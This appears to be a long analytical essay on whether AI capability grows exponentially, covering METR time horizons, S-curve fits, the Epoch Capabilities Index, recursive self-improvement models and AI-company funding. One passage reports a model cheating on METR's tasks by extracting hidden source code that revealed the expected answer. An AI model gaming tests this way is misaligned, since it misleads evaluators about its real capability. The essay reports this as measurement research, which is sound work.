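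In percentage points, progress over the last six weeks was about three times as fast as over the previous four months. Another measure is each score divided by the part still missing, which for 62.7 per cent is 62.7/37.3, or 1.7. This ratio rose from 0.005 to 0.43 to 1.7, doubling about every three weeks in both periods. The same three scores therefore show either sharp acceleration or steady exponential growth, depending on the measure. With only 37 points left to gain, the percentages will soon plateau too.

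The last score also depends on the software around the model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software that ARC Prize uses to compare models, and 99.9 per cent on the same day with software using OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. When scores are near 100 per cent, you can't tell from a test whether one model is slightly better than another or vastly better. For this reason, Epoch AI declared FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, saturated in September 2026. The best score had been about 5 per cent in July 2025, and Astra reached 97.6 per cent on a corrected version.

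### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced a measure with no top score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes half the time. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model takes.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, describe the procedure in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The version METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 software tasks, each with written instructions and a program that marks the result. Engineers make about four timed attempts at a typical task, and METR averages the successful times. For 29 per cent of the tasks it had too few usable times and relied on an expert's figure instead. METR then runs each model on the tasks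 several times and fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, α reflects the model's ability and β is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. At the 50 per cent horizon the left side of the equation is zero, so log₂ t = α/β.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. On METR's original tasks, it had a horizon of 137 minutes at 50 per cent success and 25 minutes at 80 per cent, according to a forum post by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. These two figures give a curve with β of about 0.56 and α of about 4.0. On this curve, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about 43 per cent, and GPT-5 would finish an eight-hour task about 26 per cent of the time.

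A model with a two-hour horizon has a 50 per cent success rate on two-hour tasks, in good part because it nearly always solves some of them and nearly always fails others. When METR ran a model repeatedly on the same task, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases. Nguyen and Fithian would have expected 60 per cent if the runs were independent.

These calculations don't use release dates. Nothing in the method makes the horizons grow exponentially, so if they do, that is a finding about the models and the tasks.

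### One change of slope or a rising rate?

The table gives some of METR's time horizons. The first four come from its January 2026 post *Time Horizon 1.1* and predate a March correction that lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
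| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

On a logarithmic chart the points lie close to a straight line, but the slope depends on where the line starts. In its January post, METR estimated the doubling time at about 196 days over the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for horizons at 80 per cent success, and in June Anthropic described a doubling "roughly every four months".

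These rates lead to very different forecasts. The last column shows how many months it would take at each rate to get from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to a working month (about 167 hours).

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Months from 12 hours to a working month |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | 24 |
| 131 days | 6.9-fold | 16 |
| About 4 months | 8-fold | 15 |
| 89 days | 17-fold | 11 |

The fall from 196 to 131 to 89 days is compatible with a single change of slope, although it looks like Kurzweil's law. The three periods overlap, since the longest contains both of the others. If growth had sped up just once, at the start of 2024, the line from 2023 would mix one slow year with two fast ones and give a value in between.

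If the rate had kept rising, the doubling time would also have fallen below 89 days by mid-2026, but the later estimates are longer. They cover different models and, in one case, a different success rate, so they don't show that progress slowed. However, the case for a rising rate then depends on one change, like the kink in Nagy and colleagues' data on computing.

### Errors in the horizons

METR says that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in May 2026. The longest of those tasks take a person about 30 hours, and there are few of them. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs a good number of tasks that the model fails, and the best models fail too few.

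The uncertainty was already large just below that level. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the range for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. The top is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is 15 months of progress, so nobody could tell from this model alone whether the trend had sped up or slowed down.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

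The slope of the trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 per cent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version.

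An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, and so leaves the doubling time the same, but an error that grew with task length would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, the times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

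### Equal multiples and equal steps

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let that amount vary with task length and fitted their version to the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks. They tested it by repeatedly leaving out a fifth of the task families and predicting the results on those from the rest. It was more accurate than METR's curve on all 12 of their measures, and most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

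They found that tasks that take a person about 30 minutes are, on average, hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take about 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

GPT-4 was at the bottom of this flat stretch in 2023, and the best models had moved past the stretch by early 2025. Some of the growth in horizons during those two years may therefore have required less improvement than the chart suggests. That weakens the comparison between periods, because the lines from 2023 and 2024 both include part of the flat stretch.

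It doesn't remove the trend, though, and Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge the exponential growth. Their statistical model also scores each AI's ability from its results on every task, without converting them into human time. When rescaled to fit on METR's chart, these scores almost match METR's horizons. So METR's straight line may describe steady growth in a more general ability, even where its horizons in minutes are inaccurate.

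Task difficulty doesn't rise evenly from 2 to 30 minutes, and it may not do so from 30 hours to 300 either. Even if models improved at a steady pace, their time horizon could grow quickly across another range where difficulty barely rises, or stall where it rises sharply.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests and does not use human completion times. It uses the pattern of scores to estimate how capable each model is and how hard each test is. When the best models all pass an old test, harder tests are used to distinguish them, so the index has no fixed ceiling.

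Its units are arbitrary, however. Epoch could add 1,000 to every score without losing any information, so a rise from 150 to 165 doesn't mean that a model has become 10 per cent more capable. The useful comparison is between rates of increase, though this assumes that a point represents the same gain in capability at every level.

On Epoch's figures, the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI calculated a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index. The pace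 has thus been roughly steady since a single acceleration in 2024.

A steady rise on this index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the index has risen about five points with each doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. A rise of fifteen points a year therefore implies three doublings a year, or one every four months, in line with the later estimates from METR's data.

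The best evidence for a second acceleration comes from one company, Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there in the autumn of 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own capability index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought most of this speed-up probably came from using AI in research.

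*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent rate as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15, close to Epoch's figure for the whole field. Before April 2024, the field gained about 8 points a year. Successive rates of 8, 15 and 29 are what one would expect if Kurzweil were right, and they are stronger evidence than METR's three overlapping periods because the rate changes twice.

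There are several reasons for caution about the last number. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals, which a company can do without the best models anywhere improving faster. METR warned that the pace from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. dprkay shows that a jump with the Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the data well. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concedes that the jump could explain all the data from public models, with progress otherwise steady. The case for a steeper slope depends on models that Anthropic hadn't released.

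This disagreement should not last long. Anthropic has little left to catch up on, so if it keeps improving at nearly twice the earlier rate, the best score on Epoch's index will have to rise faster too. By September 2026, that score was not clearly rising faster.

### An S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025

An exponential isn't the only curve that fits METR's data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that an S-curve does at least as well. METR had considered one and concluded that its midpoint lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues took 15 models, each among the best of its time, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted

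h = γ / (1 + e^−(δ₁d + δ₂))

where h is the horizon, d the release date, γ the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing. The midpoint came out at 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, which this fit puts in early June 2025, so the fit implies a plateau at twice the horizon of that time. According to the figures in tdo's post, OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 92 minutes on METR's original tasks, and xAI's Grok 4, from July, had one of 110 minutes. If the curve runs between those values at its midpoint, the ceiling is between 3.1 and 3.7 hours. The curve needn't match either model exactly, but its mean squared error of 27 means it typically misses by about five minutes. Even if the entire error fell on Grok 4, the ceiling would be at most about 4.3 hours.

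Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in the month the paper appeared, and its horizon was about 12 hours. Mythos Preview followed with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Part of the gap between these horizons and the paper's ceiling comes from METR's change of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon from 137 minutes to 214. Raising the highest possible ceiling in the same proportion gives 6.8 hours. The range for Opus 4.6 starts below that, at 5 hours, so that model alone doesn't quite rule out the plateau, but Mythos Preview makes it very hard to defend.

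The way Ge and colleagues measured errors helps to explain what went wrong. They minimised squared errors in the horizon, whereas METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon. Suppose a curve is 20 per cent too low for every model. For a model with a 100-minute horizon, it misses by 20 minutes and the squared error is 400. For a model with a one-minute horizon, the squared error is 0.04, so the first model counts 10,000 times as much. Giving GPT-4 a horizon of zero instead of 3.5 minutes would add less to the total squared error than missing a 100-minute model by four minutes.

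The fit depends almost entirely on models from the last year or so, which rose along a nearly straight line when measured in hours. An S-curve is nearly straight around its midpoint, so the fitted midpoint fell in that period. On a logarithmic scale, a 20 per cent error counts equally for every model, so the six earlier years carry more weight.

Neither choice is simply a mistake. Someone who wants to know how many hours of work a model can do next year may care most about errors in hours. Ge and colleagues admitted that it was unfair to compare their fit with METR's by squared error in hours, because only their curve had been fitted to minimise it. They wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, and said that continued exponential growth was also plausible. They were right that the data couldn't locate a ceiling, but this was also true of the ceiling they Proposed,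 which was later exceeded, as were Modis's limits on transistors and internet use.

### Two S-curves multiplied together

Their second model has a better rationale. It splits a language model's ability into a base, which comes from training on large amounts of text, and reasoning, which developers began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. Each part follows its own S-curve, and reasoning multiplies the base:

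horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The fit to METR's results puts the midpoint of the base curve at 21 November 2024 and that of the reasoning curve at 6 June 2026. On this account, the base was already nearing its limit when reasoning became the main source of progress, and the shift between them made overall progress look exponential. The forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens.

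Kurzweil assumes that the next S-curve will arrive on time, while Ge and colleagues assume no new curve until someone finds one. Ge and colleagues concede that METR's data can't be used to determine which assumption is better, since that depends on whether researchers make another advance as large as reasoning.

They also prove that the product of several such curves, spaced evenly in time, grows exponentially at its fastest rate while every curve is still in its early exponential phase. The growth rate then declines as the curves level off one after another. METR's series instead sped up after 2024. The two-part model can allow for this because reasoning enters as something new partway through, but the speed-up then comes from a breakthrough that a forecaster in 2023 would have left out.

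The second model's prediction can be tested soon. In this model, reasoning reached half its eventual strength in June 2026, so further gains in reasoning could at most double the horizon. The base was already past its midpoint, so it too could at most double. Together, these gains would raise the horizon less than fourfold after June 2026. A horizon that doubles every four months would pass that limit by February 2027. GPT-6 Astra's score in September stayed on Epoch's earlier trend, which is some evidence against a plateau that began in July.

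### Longer tasks and real work

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which METR published on 20 November, adds tasks that would take people far longer than any in METR's earlier suite, some of them open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

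Developers can train a model intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, and most of METR's earlier tasks were of this kind. METR's trend may therefore describe the fastest-improving part of AI. Naam makes this argument from data on the work that companies give their models. He estimates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, while extrapolations from benchmarks imply tasks 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from whose work is timed, because an expert who knows a project well may need a tenth of the time that METR's engineers take.

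A constant gap wouldn't affect the doubling time, but Naam thinks this one is widening. OpenAI's figures show how that could happen. In *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), the company estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Putting METR's type of curve through the middle of each range gives these rough horizons:

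| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Measured by the length of tasks that agents complete 50 per cent of the time, progress on real research tasks was only a little slower than METR's trend. At an 80 per cent success rate it was far slower, because the agents improved more on long tasks than on the short ones they should already have been able to do reliably. Progress at 50 per cent helps researchers who can easily check results and discard failures, but those who have to rely on the result need progress at 80 per cent.

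Both rows extend the curve to tasks shorter than those it was fitted to, so the exact times are uncertain. Some failures may also come from vague instructions or broken tools, which would limit the 80 per cent horizon however good the models became. OpenAI's researchers may have given the agents harder work as the agents improved, in which case both doubling times are too long.

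## Whether AI now speeds up its own development

AI agents that do research could help to build their own successors, which is Kurzweil's first claim applied to AI itself. For his law to hold, this feedback has to be strong enough to keep progress exponential. A slightly more general form of his equation shows how strong that is:

dW/dt = k × W^p

W is the level of the technology, k is the people, money and computing that go into improving it, and p is the strength of the feedback. The growth rate of W, in proportion to its size, is k × W^(p − 1). Kurzweil's model assumes that p is exactly 1, so the growth rate stays constant and W grows exponentially. If p is above 1, the growth rate rises with W and growth is hyperbolic. If p is below 1, W keeps growing, but its growth rate falls.

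In the table, W starts at 1 and k is 0.2 for all three technologies, so each initially grows at 20 per cent a year.

| Feedback | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 10 | Growth rate in year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 11% |
| p = 1 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 20% |
| p = 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 25 | Infinite | 100% |

Only the last row describes an explosion in the ordinary sense. Even a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest grows exponentially, as noted in a blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy.

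### Why Moore's law needed more researchers

Moore's law is the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, found that keeping it going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

This gives a rough value for p. If doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of improvement, a constant growth rate requires the number of researchers to rise in proportion to W^(1 − p). The number of transistors doubled every two years between 1971 and 2014, which multiplied it by about 3 million. If that took an 18-fold increase in researchers, p was about 0.8.

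So the feedback that Kurzweil describes was real. By the end of the period, each researcher was adding about 165,000 times as many transistors per chip each year as in 1971, and computer-assisted design surely helped. But chips by then had 3 million times as many transistors, so each researcher's contribution in percentage terms was an eighteenth of its 1971 level. If the industry had kept its research at the 1971 level, then with the same p the number of transistors per chip would have grown about 1,000-fold by 2014, and the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to about eight.

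A chart of transistor counts hides this because it leaves out the growing effort behind the straight line. Charts of AI capability also leave out effort. Epoch AI's index has risen steadily since 2024, but staff numbers at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Training compute grew even faster. One would expect steady progress under those conditions if p were below 1.

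The main thing that lowers p is that researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, and can find each only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples from AI: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the amount of data. Researchers working in parallel also duplicate some of each other's work.

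Ramez Naam's suggestion about the difficulty of creating a mind would make p much lower. If the total effort needed to build a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, and AI supplies all of that effort in proportion to its own intelligence, then p is 0 and intelligence rises by the same amount each year. If the effort rises with the cube, p is −1 and the yearly gain shrinks. In both cases AI would improve itself without human help, but its percentage growth would still slow. Nobody has measured how fast the difficulty rises, so Naam's exponents are only illustrations.

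### Can extra labour replace scarce computing?

AI could raise p by supplying research labour, since a company can run thousands of copies of a good model. I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, pointing out that it might not follow if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, or if research also needs something the machines can't supply.

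One likely shortage is computing for experiments. Researchers usually have to train a model with a new method to find out whether the method works. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing for experiments and other preparatory work, and the rest for final training runs. A million automated researchers would have far more ideas than the present staff, but they would have to test them on the same chips.

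How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that research output depends equally on labour L and experimental computing E:

output = [½L^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½E^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

When σ is 0, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to the square root of L × E. The table starts with one unit of each and increases only the labour.

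| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.61 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is below 1, a shortage of chips limits research output even with unlimited labour. If it is 1 or above, more labour can make up for any shortage. The data don't show which is true of AI research. Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025 to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative price of labour and computing, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

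People who expect an explosion can reply that better researchers get more out of each experiment. They choose more informative tests, try ideas on small models first, and find more efficient algorithms, which let the same chips run more experiments. This is a good reply as long as what works on small models also works on large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute, which suggests that this isn't always so. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency is capped at the amount of compute. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. After that, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more chips.

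More capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing and so eases the shortage. This loop already works for individual companies, but it is slower than improving software because it depends on building power stations and chip factories.

### Two conditions for an explosion

Most models of this feedback treat researchers as interchangeable, so that enough weak ones can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because he doubts that any number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

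His model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a unit of computing yields on those tasks. He holds the numbers of human researchers and chips fixed and asks whether progress would still accelerate.

It does so only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit research output. Tadepalli's central value for the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61. At that value, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks would raise research output at most sixfold, and on 90 per cent of the tasks at most about 370-fold. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing is spread over more and more tasks, so each task gets less.

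Each condition is a ratio that must exceed 1, which is equivalent to p exceeding 1 in the long run. For efficiency, the ratio is

growth in efficiency / growth in research effort = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

where both rates are logarithmic and correspond to roughly 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold growth a year.

For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizons, which double every 131 days, and attributes 46 per cent of their growth to better software. From the lengths of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work people still have to do. This gives a ratio of 3.45, well above the threshold.

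Both ratios are very uncertain, with 95 per cent ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible inputs, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of them. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges to span the published evidence, which is too noisy to support a precise figure. The efficiency condition was the harder one to meet in 80 per cent of the combinations. He combines four estimates of efficiency growth, ranging from 0.09 to 1.17 a year, which would put the efficiency ratio between 0.1 and 1.4.

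The comfortable margin for capability is also somewhat doubtful. Tadepalli assumes that AI automates research tasks in order of length, but a ten-minute decision about which experiment to run may be harder to automate than a week of programming. He also leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which makes an explosion look easier. But he counts research judgement better than any person's only as extra efficiency, which may understate its value.

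### What AI companies report about themselves

Most of the evidence about automated AI research comes from the companies that sell AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes the company handing over a growing share of AI development to its models. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, and that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code as in 2024.

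Neither figure measures research progress. Extra code isn't necessarily useful, and programming is only part of a researcher's work. If programming takes 40 per cent of a researcher's time and Claude does all of it instantly, the other 60 per cent remains, so the researcher can work at most 1.7 times as fast.

Anthropic's later R&D Automation Index covers more of the work. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI* (2026), its scale runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works without human involvement. At level 4, AI "leads", which means it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had reached this level for 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It had reached at least level 3, where it does large pieces under close direction, for more than 90 per cent of the work.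 It hadn't reached level 5 in anything Anthropic measured.

Anthropic made these ratings with its own models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. The jump from 1 to 26 per cent may exaggerate the change. A category counts only once it crosses the line between levels 3 and 4, so a modest improvement could move many categories across it at once.

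Another Anthropic study suggests that human attention is now scarce. The company's agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to respond, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. If people took just as long to respond, an infinitely fast agent would finish a session only 1.25 times as quickly, so faster models alone would save little time. The waiting is less wasteful than it sounds, because one person can supervise several agents and an idle agent costs little.

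OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. So far, though, its models have kept improving at about the same steady pace as the field as a whole. That share may have been close to zero at the start, and the benefits of the increase may take time to appear.

There is less independent evidence on open-ended research, and what Cunningham and colleagues cite is mixed. In a 2025 study by Si and colleagues, AI's research ideas earned high ratings compared with people's. But Trehan and Chopra's 2026 paper on four attempts at autonomous research found that AI had weaknesses in research taste and execution. Four attempts are too few to show how often AI would succeed, but the weakness in taste fits METR's finding that models do worse on work that calls for judgement.

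### How much faster research would have to get

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the feedback directly. They multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1:

- The return to research, which is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They put both at threefold a year, so the ratio is 1.
- The gain in research effort from each extra point on Epoch's index.
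- The number of points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by one natural-log unit, or about 2.7-fold. They estimate 6.5.

Each extra point must therefore raise research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15 per cent. To test this, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released with Anthropic's coding agent in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave staff no benefit and recent models made them four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff said in a survey, the gain is ln 4 / 16, or about 9 per cent a point. Productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold to reach the 15 per cent threshold. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, although it appears to be getting stronger.

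They acknowledge that this calculation is rough, and plausible changes to it could reverse the answer. The highest estimate of algorithmic progress they cite, tenfold a year, would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent. But staff are only one part of research effort, and if salaries make up a third of the cost, as one estimate suggests, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises total effort by only about 3 per cent per percentage point.

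The fourfold gain is probably too high as well. In a 2025 experiment by METR, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers thought they had worked faster. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also doubts the figure, but argues that a gain of that size would speed up progress more than Anthropic estimated. Anthropic put the productivity gain needed to double the overall pace of progress at about ten times the gain it observed, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood Research guesses that fivefold would be enough, in which case a true fourfold gain would already have nearly doubled the pace.

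### Has the feedback started at Anthropic?

Anthropic's assessments in 2026 were cautious. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the company's findings, reports that its models began to improve faster with Claude Mythos Preview, and that the company attributed this to human research rather than AI. Its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 still reported no sustained doubling of the pace of improvement that Anthropic could attribute to AI.

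METR's November assessment, which put Anthropic's recent progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, is the strongest evidence so far for the feedback. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, and found that growth in computing didn't explain it. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a 90 per cent increase, it sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That is large but less than a doubling, so METR's estimate doesn't contradict the system card.

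METR put the overall acceleration at 1.3 to 3 and called the 80 per cent figure very uncertain. Staff mostly used Claude as an assistant, and its autonomous contributions were still minor. In informal polls, the highest answers from employees were that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. A 12-fold speedup would have roughly met Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for a 16-point gain, but the latest model was probably more than 16 points ahead.

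Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but said it was hard to tell by how much. Naam's objection that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals still applies.

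The earlier acceleration, in 2024, is poor evidence that AI speeds up its own development. Epoch AI notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, and it came before Anthropic released its coding agent. People developed the first reasoning models, so only the more recent speed-up at Anthropic could be due in large part to AI doing research.

Dario Amodei wrote in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, "is starting to happen across the industry". Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that he considered this serious enough to call for government regulation and a broader slowdown. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so he had a reason to make its technology sound powerful, though calling for a slowdown seems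 unlikely to attract investors.

The best argument for his view is that weak feedback today is poor evidence of how strong the feedback will be after more automation. In Tadepalli's model, the ceiling on research output rises from sixfold to 370-fold as the automated share increases from 50 to 90 per cent. A company could therefore see modest gains for years and then very large ones, if it had enough computing power to run the extra researchers.

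But AI can speed up research without making it keep accelerating. If every researcher gets an assistant that makes the work go 1.7 times as fast, k rises once, and if p is below 1 the growth rate then starts to fall again. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations growth spurts. Suppose that two processes each account for half the computation needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminates the computation for that process, the total falls only by half, and the spurt ends. A year of faster progress at one company could be a growth spurt or the start of acceleration that sustains itself.

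## How to allow for an interruption in a forecast

Anyone who extends METR's trend into 2027 assumes that AI developers will keep getting the money and chips they need, and that they will keep using them. There are three ways this could go wrong:

- In a collapse of funding, investors, lenders or customers stop paying, as they did in the late 1980s.
- In a supply slowdown, developers have the money but can't get chips, power or data fast enough to keep growing at the old rate.
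- In a deliberate pause, a developer or a government stops work that it could afford to continue, usually for the sake of safety.

A collapse of funding can last for years, because investors who have lost money are slow to return. A supply slowdown lowers the growth rate but rarely stops growth. A pause can end suddenly, and developers may quickly recover some of the lost progress if they kept working on ideas and collecting chips during it.

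### How 2026 compares with the 1980s

Governments paid for much of the expert-systems boom. According to Haigh in Communications of the ACM, a US government-sponsored consortium put more than $500 million into Cyc, an attempt to write down enough everyday knowledge for a computer to learn the rest by reading. Today private companies pay for most AI work with money from sales, borrowing and new shares. No single agency can cut their funding as DARPA cut its contractors' funding, but lenders and shareholders often lose confidence at the same time.

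AI revenue is far larger than it was in the 1980s. Anthropic took in $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. Its revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. Nolan (2026) noted the slowdown in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Revenue had grown 2.4-fold from the first quarter to the second, but grew 1.5-fold from the second to the third. The company also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Even so, revenue that grows 1.5-fold every quarter grows more than fourfold in a year.

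(Anthropic's net loss for the nine months was $104 billion, a much more alarming figure. Most of it came from changes in the accounting value of notes that holders can convert into shares, and of similar liabilities, so it says little about the cost of running the business.)

The expert-systems industry had few lasting customers. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and around 250 that had spent at least $10 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. These figures don't show how much the largest few customers pay, so Anthropic could still depend heavily on them.

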